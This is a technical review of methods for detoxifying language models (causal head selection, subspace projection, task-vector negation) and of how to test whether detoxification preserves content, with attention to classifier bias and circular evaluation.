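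### Necessity and sufficiency

The definitions come from Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*. Let Y be a label and Z a feature of the labelled object, and write Y(Z = z) for the label that the object would have if someone set the feature to z. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is

PNS = P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y, Y(Z = z) = y)

This is the probability that the label appears when the feature is present and disappears when it is absent. Wang and Jordan give the example of pictures labelled "dog". A dog's face is both necessary and sufficient for the label. Grass often appears in pictures of dogs, but it is not sufficient, because adding grass to a picture of something else doesn't make it a picture of a dog. A dog's face together with four legs is not necessary, because a dog with a missing leg is still a dog.

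Nobody can observe the same object with and without the feature, so the data do not determine the PNS. But there is a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

If 90% of texts would be toxic with a feature added and 20% with it removed, the PNS is at least 0.7. It is exactly 0.7 if adding the feature never makes a toxic text clean.

A high PNS does not guarantee that content is preserved, because PNS is defined only by the effect on the label. In system A from the example of the four complaints, setting u to 1 always makes a complaint rude and setting it to 0 always makes it polite, so u has a PNS of 1 for rudeness. But changing u also changes whether the computer is broken, which is the worst failure of restrictiveness in that example.

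### From a probability to a score

Calculating the lower bound without experiments requires further assumptions. In Wang and Jordan's causal graph, the parts of an object, such as the pixels of a picture, influence its label and are correlated with one another through an unobserved common cause C. They prove that the bound can be calculated under three conditions:

1. The object determines C (pinpointability).
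2. For every value of C, the parts on which the feature depends can still take all their values (positivity).
3. These parts can occur in every combination (observability).

They then derive a formula for the case in which the label is a linear function of the feature and C, plus noise with variance σ². CausalDetox applies it to each head. For text i, let zᵢ be the head's activation and cᵢ the estimated value of C, and let β and γ be the weights that a linear regression gives them when it predicts the toxicity label. Write bᵢ = βᵀ(zᵢ − z̄) for the head's part of the prediction and gᵢ = γᵀ(cᵢ − c̄) for the part that comes from C, where z̄ and c̄ are averages. The head's score is

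(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (bᵢ² + 2bᵢgᵢ) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ ((bᵢ + gᵢ)² − gᵢ²)

The right-hand side is the variation in the predicted label when the regression uses both the head and C, minus the variation due to the C part alone. This is an ordinary regression statistic, and it has a causal meaning only if the assumptions hold. Wang and colleagues call it log PNS, but they omit a constant from the original formula. Without the constant, the score can be positive, unlike the logarithm of a probability, so it can be used to rank heads but not to measure how necessary or sufficient any of them is.

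Other things being equal, the term 2bᵢgᵢ also gives a higher score to a head whose contribution rises and falls with the shared context. Suppose the predictions of two heads each have a variance of 1, as does the part from C. If the first head's part is uncorrelated with C's and the second's has a correlation of 0.6, the second head scores 2.2 times as high as the first. If the shared context is the topic, the higher-scoring head is the one more likely to carry content.

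The causal graph is also a problem. Wang and Jordan assume that the object causes its label because annotators look at the object before they label it. Annotators of a toxicity data set look at sentences, not a model's activations. A sentence influences both its label and the activations, and changing a head cannot change the label of a sentence the model has already read. An engineer needs to know whether the head affects the toxicity of what the model writes next, which these labels do not record.

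### An unsupervised model inside the method

C is not observed, so Wang and colleagues estimate it. They describe it as whatever the heads share, such as topic, meaning and style, because they process the same prompt. They train a variational autoencoder to compress the activations into 32 numbers, which they use as cᵢ. In one passage, the autoencoder receives the joined activations of all heads, but the notation in another suggests that it receives those of a single head.

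The autoencoder receives no labels for topic, meaning or style, so CausalDetox relies on an unsupervised latent variable model to separate context from toxicity. Some of the ambiguity in such models is harmless here. If the 32 numbers are a rotated version of the true context, the regression adjusts its weights and makes the same predictions. Wang and Jordan likewise need to recover C only up to an invertible transformation.

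The harmful ambiguity is what the 32 numbers in c contain. The autoencoder learns from toxic and clean versions of the same texts, so toxicity is one of the main differences in its training data, and nothing makes it leave toxicity out. Suppose a head tracks toxicity with only a little noise. If c contains only the topic, the regression relies on the head and gives it a high score. If c also contains toxicity, the regression relies on c instead, and the head's weight β and score fall to zero. The same unlabelled activations are compatible with both outcomes. If 32 numbers are too few to hold the topic, the opposite error can occur, and a head can score highly because it carries a topic that correlates with toxicity.

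Wang and Jordan's algorithm calculates the bound only after checking pinpointability, positivity and observability. Wang and colleagues describe checking that c is stable across runs when they encode held-out samples repeatedly. Stability is useful, but an autoencoder could still store toxicity in c every time.

### The dispute over inferred confounders

Statisticians have argued about a closely related idea, the deconfounder, since *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* introduced it in 2018. The deconfounder estimates the effects of multiple causes on one outcome when an unobserved confounder influences both the causes and the outcome. A confounder that affects several causes makes them correlated, so the method fits a factor model to the causes, uses the inferred factor as a substitute for the confounder, and estimates the effects with the substitute held fixed. The paper claimed that this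 required weaker assumptions than the classical approach, which assumes that researchers have observed all confounders.

D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gave counterexamples. One of them is linear and Gaussian, and a small version of it fits the present case. Let three heads each equal the confounder plus independent noise of variance 1, and let toxicity be a weighted sum of the heads and the confounder, plus noise. Two models with opposite conclusions fit the same data:

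| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the confounder | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of the confounder on toxicity | 1 | 2 |
| Effect of each head on toxicity | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Variance of the noise in toxicity | 1 | 0.25 |
| Covariance of each head with toxicity | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Variance of toxicity | 2.72 | 2.72 |

In model 1, each head makes the text more toxic. In model 2, each head makes it less toxic, but a stronger confounder hides this. All the variables are Gaussian, so the variances and covariances contain all the information in the data. In D'Amour's numerical example, the data were consistent with effects of the wrong sign and with effects nearly twice as large as the true ones. Adding more causes did not help in general.

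D'Amour proved that a more informative factor model does not solve the problem unless one restricts the form of the relationship between the outcome, the causes and the confounder. If the causes leave some doubt about the confounder, the data do not show how the confounder and the outcome are related among cases with the same causes. If the causes leave no doubt, each pattern of causes occurs with only one value of the confounder. For example, if the activations always reveal whether a text is about immigration, the activations of an immigration text never occur with another topic. This violates positivity. The only exception is the trivial case in which the confounder makes no difference to the result.

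In D'Amour's simulation with six yes-or-no causes and 15,000 data points, a weak penalty of the kind used to stabilise training could move the estimated effect anywhere within the range the data allowed. The penalty had little influence once two proxy variables were added. A proxy is a variable that the confounder influences but that has no causal connection to the outcome or the causes. For example, the product category a customer selects before writing a complaint might be a proxy for the complaint's topic. But someone has to collect this information, so a proxy resembles a weak content label.

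Wang and Blei, who invented the deconfounder, defended it against separate criticism by Ogburn and colleagues. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes: A Reply to Ogburn et al.* (2019) states that the theorems need a factor model that fits the causes and pinpoints the substitute confounder, and that the method is not a black-box solution. Ogburn and colleagues answered with *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) then refined the assumptions and showed that the counterexamples violated them.

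The refined theory assumes that no unobserved variable confounds only one cause with the outcome, and that one function of the causes determines the variable that makes them independent. In an April 2020 update, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these assumptions are enough for a factor model to control for confounding. The assumptions may still not hold in a given application, and Wang and Blei accept that some of them can't be checked. They also accept that a substitute confounder determined by the causes violates positivity for the whole set of causes, so their identification theorems need further technical assumptions.

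Wang and Jordan avoid part of D'Amour's objection by considering features that depend on only a few parts of the object. Positivity can hold for one head even if it fails for all 1,024 together, so scoring heads one at a time is sensible. They need C to define what changing one feature would do to the rest of the object, not to correct for confounding, since their graph contains no confounder between the object and its label.

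But their factor model, like the deconfounder's, assumes that the parts are independent once C is known. Attention heads are unlikely to meet this assumption, because the outputs of heads in one layer feed into the next. Even among prompts with the same topic and style, the output of a head in layer 10 can depend on that of a head in layer 9. The 32 numbers would have to capture all these connections too.

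In their methods section, Wang and colleagues write that they "do not claim full structural-equation causal identification of the language model". They call the PNS a principled criterion for selecting components under the latent factor assumption. They also acknowledge that the selected heads may differ from the true mechanism if the autoencoder misses some confounders. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they call the heads "causally responsible" for toxic generation.

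### What the experiments with CausalDetox show

Experiments that change a head and observe the output are better evidence about the heads than the score is. Wang and colleagues switched off heads of LLaMA-3-8B in order of their score and measured the toxicity of its continuations with Detoxify, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching off the top 36 heads lowered toxicity steadily from 0.250 to 0.209. Switching off the 36 heads that a probe ranked highest lowered it only to 0.239, after it had first risen to 0.258 at 12 heads. The score therefore seems to find heads that matter for toxic output, whether or not the theory behind it is correct.

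Steering gave larger reductions. The table shows the main results for LLaMA-3-8B and the strongest setting. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, so lower is better. A language model scored fluency from 0 (incoherent) to 2 (fluent).

| Data | Steering | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | None | 0.250 | 13.0 | 1.50 |
| ToxiGen | Heads selected by probe | 0.208 | 19.4 | 1.49 |
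| ToxiGen | CausalDetox, 36 heads, α = 5 | 0.183 | 13.0 | 1.74 |
| ParaDetox | None | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| ParaDetox | CausalDetox, 36 heads, α = 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| ParaDetox | CausalDetox, 72 heads, α = 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

At moderate strength, CausalDetox did better than probe selection on all four models and all three sets of texts. The largest difference was 0.053 on the toxicity scale, reported as 5.34% in the abstract. The toxicity of 0.011 in the bottom row is much less impressive, because text with a fluency of 0.45 is mostly incoherent. Mistral-7B similarly reached a toxicity of 0.046 on the same data, with a perplexity of 71.8 and a fluency of 0.30.

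Wang and colleagues cite the appendix's results for Vicuna-13B as confirmation that the method generalises to larger models. Toxicity was 0.213 without steering and between 0.204 and 0.215 with it. The table labels these rows as the older intervention method, not as CausalDetox, so they are weak evidence for or against that claim.

A variant called local intervention computes a separate steering vector for each prompt from the most similar pairs in the data. With 36 heads, it lowered toxicity on ToxiGen to 0.173. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the alignment of toxic texts with their clean versions, because toxicity returned to 0.248 when they shuffled the clean texts among the retrieved pairs. But the formula that they give for this test cannot produce such a change. For any reordering π of k clean texts,

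(1/k) Σᵢ (h(cleanπ(i)) − h(toxicᵢ)) = average of h(clean) − average of h(toxic)

where h stands for the activation. The average difference doesn't depend on which clean text goes with which toxic one, so shuffling within the group leaves the vector as it was. The experiment must have differed from the formula, perhaps by drawing clean texts from outside the group. In that case, the shuffled vector would also have contained differences in topic, and the result would show that matching topics matters, not that matching individual sentences does.

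Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the chosen heads to increase their PNS score, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Toxicity fell from 0.250 to 0.220 with 18 heads and no steering, and to 0.169 with 36 heads and steering. They say that this "successfully disentangles" toxicity in these heads, but the training target only rewards heads for predicting the toxicity label and has no term that removes topic or claims from them. Their other evidence is a plot of one head's activations, in which toxic and clean texts lie further apart after fine-tuning. This suggests that the head responds more strongly to toxicity, but does not show whether it still encodes topic or claims.

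### Was content measured?

Two human raters judged continuations of 60 prompts, 20 from each data source, under each of three conditions. They did not know which method had produced each text, but both had co-written the paper. Average toxicity was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with heads selected by probe, and 0.184 with CausalDetox. The difference between the last two is about one text in 60. Two yes-or-no ratings for each of 60 texts must average to a multiple of 1/120, but 0.240 would require 28.8 toxic ratings. Some ratings may be missing or weighted.

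The raters judged toxicity and fluency, but neither they nor the automatic measures assessed content. In the paper's examples, steering changed the content. For a prompt that begins by saying women should be submissive to their husbands, the unsteered model produced an argument that this was their natural role, while the steered model produced text that rejected the notion as outdated and recommended mutual respect. In another example, "steal jobs and commit crimes" became "seek better opportunities", followed by praise for immigrants' contribution to the country.

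These continuations reverse the original claims instead of restating them in a cleaner tone. A chatbot operator may well prefer them, but a system that edited readers' comments this way would attribute opinions to readers that they hadn't expressed. The third example is closer to the goal of detoxification. "You are such a piece of trash, nobody likes you" became a statement that the person was behaving poorly and pushing people away.

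The appendix does include a test of general ability, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The table shows accuracy with the settings that the researchers used for their main results:

| Model | Heads steered | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 36 | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 18 | 46.0% | 40.5% |

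Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads are "largely disentangled" from those responsible for reasoning. This is doubtful, because accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points on problems that contain no toxicity. Doubling the strength with 36 heads lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy further, to 40.6%. Wang and colleagues did not report this test for 72 heads, the number that almost eliminated toxicity on ParaDetox.

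### Causal effects of single words

Causally Fair Language Models (CFL) (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) applies causal analysis to text instead of activations. Its causal graph runs from a sentence's tokens to its toxicity. To estimate a token's effect, the method replaces it with alternatives in many sentences and averages the change in a toxicity classifier's score. It then trains the language model to avoid tokens with large effects.

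Replacing a word and measuring the change in toxicity score has an advantage over counting which words occur in toxic texts. The word "gay" may be common in abusive comments, but if a comment remains abusive after someone replaces it, the word's estimated effect is small. Because the researchers choose the replacement, no hidden confounder can explain the change in score.

However, the experiment measures an effect on the classifier's score, not on toxicity. Suppose the classifier gives 0.6 to "I am a gay man", the sentence from Jigsaw's early tests, and 0.1 to "I am a tall man". The estimated effect of "gay" in this context is then 0.5, which is a correct measurement of the classifier's bias.

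Replacing a word also changes content. If "lied" becomes "spoke" in a complaint about a technician, the score may fall because the accusation is gone. The estimate does not separate a word's hostility from its meaning. Replacing one word at a time may also show no large effect if a sentence expresses contempt in clean language and no single word makes it contemptuous.

### Removing a toxic subspace

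Other methods assume that toxicity occupies a few directions in a model's activations and delete those directions. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji proposed this in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace in Language Model Embeddings* (2021). They made pairs by masking toxic words and filling the gaps with other words that suit the context. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the toxic subspace, the method replaces an activation a with

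a − UUᵀa

Pairs of this kind keep most of the sentence fixed, which works well for swearing. But if the masked word is a slur, the replacement may not mention the group the slur refers to, and the toxic subspace then also encodes mentions of that group.

ProFS, which Uppaal, Dey and colleagues introduced in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (2024), builds the projection into the model's weights. It subtracts the activations of the clean text in each pair from those of the toxic text, removes a component that reflects common features of language, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the remaining differences are largest. Engineers choose how many of these directions to delete.

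That choice can decide whether content survives. Suppose that the directions of rudeness and accusations are perpendicular and equally long, that every rewrite removes rudeness, and that 20% of them also remove an accusation. The main direction of the differences is then 0.97 times rudeness plus 0.23 times accusations. The table shows what happens to a polite message that contains an accusation:

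| Directions deleted | Rudeness | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting one direction does little damage, but deleting two removes the accusation completely, even though 80% of the pairs preserved it.

The decomposition also ignores the sign of each difference, which makes it robust to pairs in which the toxic and clean texts have been swapped. But it also means that opposite errors no longer cancel, as they do in the difference of means. If 10% of rewrites remove an accusation and 10% add one, the decomposition adds these errors together, and the method may delete the direction that represents accusations.

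*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), from May, describes a more selective edit to the weights. For an input activation h, the edited weight matrix W gives

Wh − αδ · kᵀh / (‖k‖² + ε)

where k is a toxic pattern, δ is the change in output that the method subtracts, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If h equals k, the output shifts by almost exactly −αδ. If h is perpendicular to k, nothing changes. The paper treats neutral inputs as perpendicular and concludes that the edit preserves neutral behaviour.

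This conclusion depends on k containing no content. Suppose k is the rudeness direction plus 0.6 times the direction of a broken computer, as in the company's complaints, and the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1. A polite complaint about a broken computer then has kᵀh = 0.6 and ‖k‖² = 1.36, so it receives 44% of the correction intended for toxic text. By algebra, the edit affects only activations that resemble k, but whether these are the toxic ones depends on how the researchers obtained k.

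### Subtracting what a toxic model has learned

One can also make a model more toxic and then reverse the change. Ilharco and colleagues proposed this in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). Let θ be the weights of a language model and θₜ its weights after further training on toxic text. The difference τ = θₜ − θ is the task vector, and the detoxified model has the weights

θ − λτ

where λ sets the strength. The only supervision is a collection of toxic texts. Unlike a steering vector from pairs, τ does not compare toxic text with clean text on the same subjects. It compares a model before and after training on one corpus, so it includes everything that distinguishes that corpus from the original training data.

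A model trained on abusive comments learns to insult people. It also learns to write short, informal comments, discuss the subjects that attract abuse, and use the dialects common in the corpus. If raters marked harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, the model learns that dialect too. Subtracting τ pushes the model away from all of these behaviors.

To estimate roughly how large the effect on a topic could be, suppose that subtracting task vectors acts like subtracting log-probabilities, which is only an approximation. If 10% of the original model's comments mention immigrants and 50% of the toxic model's do, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1. With λ = 1, negation divides the original odds by the same factor of 9, giving 1/81. Only 1.2% of the new model's comments would then mention immigrants, whether politely or not. The new model would probably get a better score from a toxicity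 classifier, since the subject often occurs with abuse, and its perplexity on ordinary text might barely change.

Hu and colleagues address a related problem in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023). They train two small add-on modules, an expert on good text and an anti-expert on bad text. They note that the anti-expert also acquires useful abilities, because writing fluent bad text requires command of language and a coherent narrative. Their method therefore estimates what the two modules have in common, treats it as general ability, and subtracts only the rest of the anti-expert.

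The method should protect grammar and coherence, which both modules need. It protects a topic or dialect only if the expert has learned it to a similar degree. If the expert's training text rarely mentions immigrants, the subject stays in the part that the method subtracts. Comparing the modules has the same weakness as comparing two unpaired corpora. Training one module on toxic texts and the other on clean versions of the same texts would help, but the result would still depend on what the rewrites preserve.

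*Detoxification for LLM* (April 2026) uses a toxic model to clean training text instead of editing weights. In its main setting, a base model with 3 billion parameters and a toxic model with 0.5 billion produce detoxified texts, on which the researchers fine-tune GPT2-XL. The fine-tuned model was less toxic than with earlier methods such as UniDetox, although the benefit was small when the base model was larger. This approach is easier to audit than a task vector, which leaves no record of what it removed, because anyone can compare the cleaned texts with the originals.

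The table summarises what each method relies on. It includes *Breaking Bad Tokens*, which steered with sparse autoencoders, for comparison. Each guarantee covers content only if the assumption beside it holds.

| Method | Supervision | What this guarantees | What the method assumes | Checks besides toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDetox | Toxic and clean versions of texts | Steering vector is free of content if pairs match on average and concepts are linear | Pairs match; 32 unsupervised numbers capture the context | Fluency, perplexity, mathematics |
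| *Breaking Bad Tokens* | List of toxic terms, judgements of feature descriptions | Nothing about content | Sparse features correspond to true factors | Fluency, benchmarks, a few answers about toxic language |
| CFL | Toxicity classifier | Effect of a word on the classifier's score | The score reflects toxicity, and single words carry it | Perplexity, bias |
| Linear toxic subspace | Pairs with toxic words replaced | Chosen directions disappear | These directions contain no content | Transfer to other toxic corpora |
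| ProFS | Toxic and clean texts in pairs | Chosen directions disappear | The largest differences within pairs are toxicity | Perplexity, general ability |
| Negated task vector | Toxic corpus | Nothing about content | Training on the corpus teaches mainly toxicity | Perplexity |
| Anti-expert subtraction | Good and bad corpora | Nothing about content | Whatever the two modules do not share is harmful | Language modelling, mathematics |

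## How can one test whether detoxification left content alone?

If a system turns "My damn computer is still broken" into "My computer is working again", the result will score well on both toxicity and fluency, because neither measure compares the rewrite with the original. Testing whether the content survived requires comparing the meanings of the two sentences.

Tests of detoxified language models often omit this comparison. *UniDetox* (2025) generates 25 continuations of each prompt and reports how often at least one of them gets a high toxicity score. It also measures perplexity, variety of wording and accuracy on a general knowledge exam. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* uses two safety classifiers and perplexity.

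The perplexity of a model's output, judged by another model, shows only whether the text is plausible. It is more informative to measure how well the model predicts a fixed set of texts before and after detoxification. But even this can hide a large loss, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out. Suppose that an output filter makes a text about a certain group 100 times less likely. If the text has 50 tokens, its average loss per token (the negative logarithm of the probability) rises by

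ln(100) / 50 ≈ 0.09

This raises perplexity by less than 10%. In general, if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. A small rise for one group therefore does not rule out bias, although a large rise does show it.

### A test with matched pairs

A more direct test needs toxic texts with human rewrites, none of which the method has seen in training. It also needs a content encoder k, which turns each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its content. The test has four steps:

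1. Detoxify the toxic texts with the method.
2. Measure the average squared distance between the codes of the originals and of the method's outputs.
3. Do the same for the originals and the human rewrites.
4. Do the same for random pairs of originals.

Shu and colleagues normalise their scores for consistency and restrictiveness by dividing one mean squared distance by another and subtracting the result from 1. Adapted to detoxification, the score is

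1 − E ‖k(x) − k(x̂)‖² / E ‖k(x) − k(x′)‖²

where x̂ is the detoxified version of x, and x′ is another original chosen at random. With invented figures:

| Compared with the original | Mean squared distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the method | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Human rewrite | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Random other original | 0.80 | 0 |

The method's score is 1 − 0.12/0.80 = 0.85. Careful detoxification also changes the wording, so the human rewrites show how much distance to expect from it. The method moved the texts twice as far as people did, so someone should read its outputs to find out why.

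An average distance of 0.12 could mean that every text changed a little, or that 85% of the texts kept their content perfectly and the other 15% became unrelated to their originals, with an average distance of 0.80 (0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12). Looking at the individual distances and reading the worst cases can show which happened.

A score of 0.5 can also mean that the system kept no content. Suppose a system answers every message with the same bland sentence, whose code happens to be the average of all the codes. It scores 0.5 because the mean squared distance to an average is half the mean squared distance between two random texts. The adapted score can be negative, whereas the original always lies between 0 and 1.

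Scores from different test sets aren't comparable either. If all the texts were complaints about computers, random pairs might be only 0.40 apart, and the same method would score 0.70.

A system that copies its input scores 1 on content preservation, so that score has to appear next to a measure of toxicity. Running the method on the clean half of each pair, which should come back almost unchanged, would also expose a system that removes accusations from polite messages.

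When a language model continues a prompt, there is no original text to compare its output with. One can instead ask the model to summarise the test texts with and without detoxification, and compare the summaries.

### The encoder may have the same fault

This test is partly circular because the content encoder is also learned and may mix content with toxicity. If its codes also reflect insults, removing an insult increases the distance from the original. A system that leaves half of the insults in place could then score higher than the human rewrites.

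The opposite error is harder to notice. If the encoder learned from rewrites that drop accusations, a system could delete every accusation and still get a perfect score. New pairs from the same rewriters wouldn't reveal this, because their clean versions lack the accusations too. The test pairs should therefore come from other people who are told explicitly what to keep.

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) tested common measures of content preservation on sentences designed to make them fail. For each original, they produced one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed closer to the original wording but contained an error. In one of the erroneous rewrites, the Chinese president's lunch with the president of Brazil became a lunch with Brazil's first lady.

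The table shows how well each measure correlated with human ratings of content, where 1 is perfect agreement. The first column of figures averages five data sets of ordinary system outputs, from tasks such as changing sentiment or formality. The second covers the 50 detoxification examples in the new test:

| Measure | Ordinary outputs | Detoxification test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.57 | −0.45 |
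| Similarity of sentence codes | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Automatic questions and answers (QuestEval) | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style should change | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The −0.13 is not significantly different from 0, so the sentence codes did not help find the content errors. Fifty examples are few, and Pauli and colleagues built them so that similar wording would be misleading. But such cases matter for detoxification, because a good rewrite of a contemptuous message may share little wording with the original. Pauli and colleagues suspect that similarity does well on ordinary outputs because the successful ones happen to stay close to the original.

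That may explain why *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result. It used human ratings of 20 detoxification systems in nine languages. Its similarity measure compared each output with the original, weighted 0.4, and with a human rewrite, weighted 0.6. In six of the nine languages, this measure agreed with human ratings of content better than any of six general-purpose language models did, when tested on outputs from six of the systems. An encoder may therefore be good enough to compare typical systems but still miss the errors that matter most in a test of content.

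Many researchers also use similarity without a reference point. *LLM in the Loop* accepts a rewrite only if its code has a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 with that of the original. If codes have length 1, this means a squared distance of at most 0.60. How strict this is depends on how far apart unrelated texts are. With the invented figures above, it would allow rewrites with a score as low as 0.25. *LLM in the Loop* also asks the language model that wrote the rewrites whether they preserve the meaning, so the model may miss its own errors.

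### Questions that people can answer

Human raters can ignore a change of tone and look for changes in what a text claims, if someone tells them which content matters. They should not know which rewrites come from people and which from the system. Adding some rewrites with deliberate errors would show how many errors the raters miss.

Specific questions make it easier for people to check whether a rewrite kept the content. For messages to a repair desk, someone could write questions such as "Which device is broken?" and "Does the customer accuse an employee of lying?" before seeing any rewrites. One group then answers them from the originals and another from the rewrites. If the first group reports that a customer accuses a technician of lying and the second finds no accusation, the system has lost the accusation, even if it encodes the two texts similarly.

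This works only for content the questions cover. The low correlation for QuestEval suggests that generating the questions automatically doesn't solve the problem. But to write the questions, whoever runs the system has to decide what counts as content, which they need to do anyway.

### Losses that standard scores missed

The best-known evidence of such losses dates from 2021 and concerns models that are now very old. Welbl and colleagues detoxified a model with 1.4 billion parameters by filtering its training data and output and by steering it with a toxicity classifier. With the strictest combination of the two filters, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 1%, as scored by Perspective API.

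Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But after strong detoxification, they judged that most continuations that still had a very high Perspective score were harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could therefore have removed mentions of gay people instead of toxicity.

The raters also found the detoxified models' text almost as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as before, with differences of at most 4%. But the models trained on filtered data were worse than the original model at predicting Wikipedia sentences about certain groups. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for sentences about women. Among four ethnic groups, the original model was best at predicting text about Hispanic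 Americans, and filtering worsened predictions most for this group.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar damage in GPT-2 with four other detoxification set-ups. One set-up, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities.

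One test of the effect on dialect used tweets in African American English, each paired with an equivalent in White-aligned English. Because the paired tweets have the same meaning, a difference in topic can't easily explain the result. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions as on the White-aligned ones. With the strongest setting of GeDi, a detoxification method, it was almost 400 times as high.

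Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare continuations from GPT-2 with continuations from a detoxified version. Raters preferred the continuation detoxified with GeDi for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African American English as when it was in White-aligned English. The researchers blame toxicity labels that correlate with dialect and with mentions of minorities. Part of the general rise in perplexity probably occurred because they trained the detoxification methods on online comments and tested them on tweets.

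### Newer models

Current language models produce much better rewrites, but they still lose content. In *AraDetox* (August 2026), GPT and Gemini models rewrote offensive posts in several Arabic dialects. Human annotators judged that 86.25% to 92.57% of the rewrites preserved the meaning, depending on the setting.

*AraDetox* also asks annotators whether a rewrite introduces new content, which a question about preserved meaning could miss. GPT elaborated on the originals more often than Gemini did but preserved their meaning about equally well. *AraDetox* concludes that the additions generally supplement the message without changing it. Such additions may be fine in a private suggestion, which the writer can reject. But if a forum publishes the rewrite automatically, even a harmless addition attributes to the writer something they did not say.

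### When one classifier guides and grades

A detoxification method often uses a classifier to choose its training data, steer the model or filter its output. If the same classifier then grades the result, its errors disappear from view. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic. A classifier flags 80 of these, along with 50 harmless texts that mention gay people, and a filter removes everything it flags:

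| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 | 870 |
| Toxic according to the classifier | 13% | 0% |
| Actually toxic | 10% | 2.3% |
| Harmless texts removed | – | 50 |

The classifier's scores indicate complete success, although 20 toxic texts remain and 50 harmless ones are gone. Welbl and colleagues avoided this problem in their output filter by using a different classifier from the one that graded the results. But they filtered the training data with Perspective because it most closely matched the target of the automatic evaluation.

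Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity across the field. Among the papers they reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then graded those classifiers against Perspective. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could do well because the standard contained the same mistakes.

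A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *UniDetox* reports results from both Detoxify and Perspective, but Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. Hartmann and colleagues note that, according to its documentation, Detoxify rates profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. If both classifiers overrate the toxicity of the same harmless texts, their agreement is weak evidence.

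Using the same classifier for training and evaluation does not always change the conclusion. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) used a toxicity classifier as the reward for training a language model, then scored continuations of 500 prompts with that classifier and three others. With one of the two training targets, every version of the paper's method produced much less toxicity than standard training according to all four classifiers. The size of the advantage depended on the classifier. For one version, it was about fourfold according to one classifier and about tenfold according to two others. This is good evidence that the improvement was not specific to the reward classifier, but all four classifiers measure toxicity, so their agreement does not show whether the content changed.

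Older results will be harder to check once Perspective closes. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but nobody will be able to use it to score a new model's output. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with documented versions.
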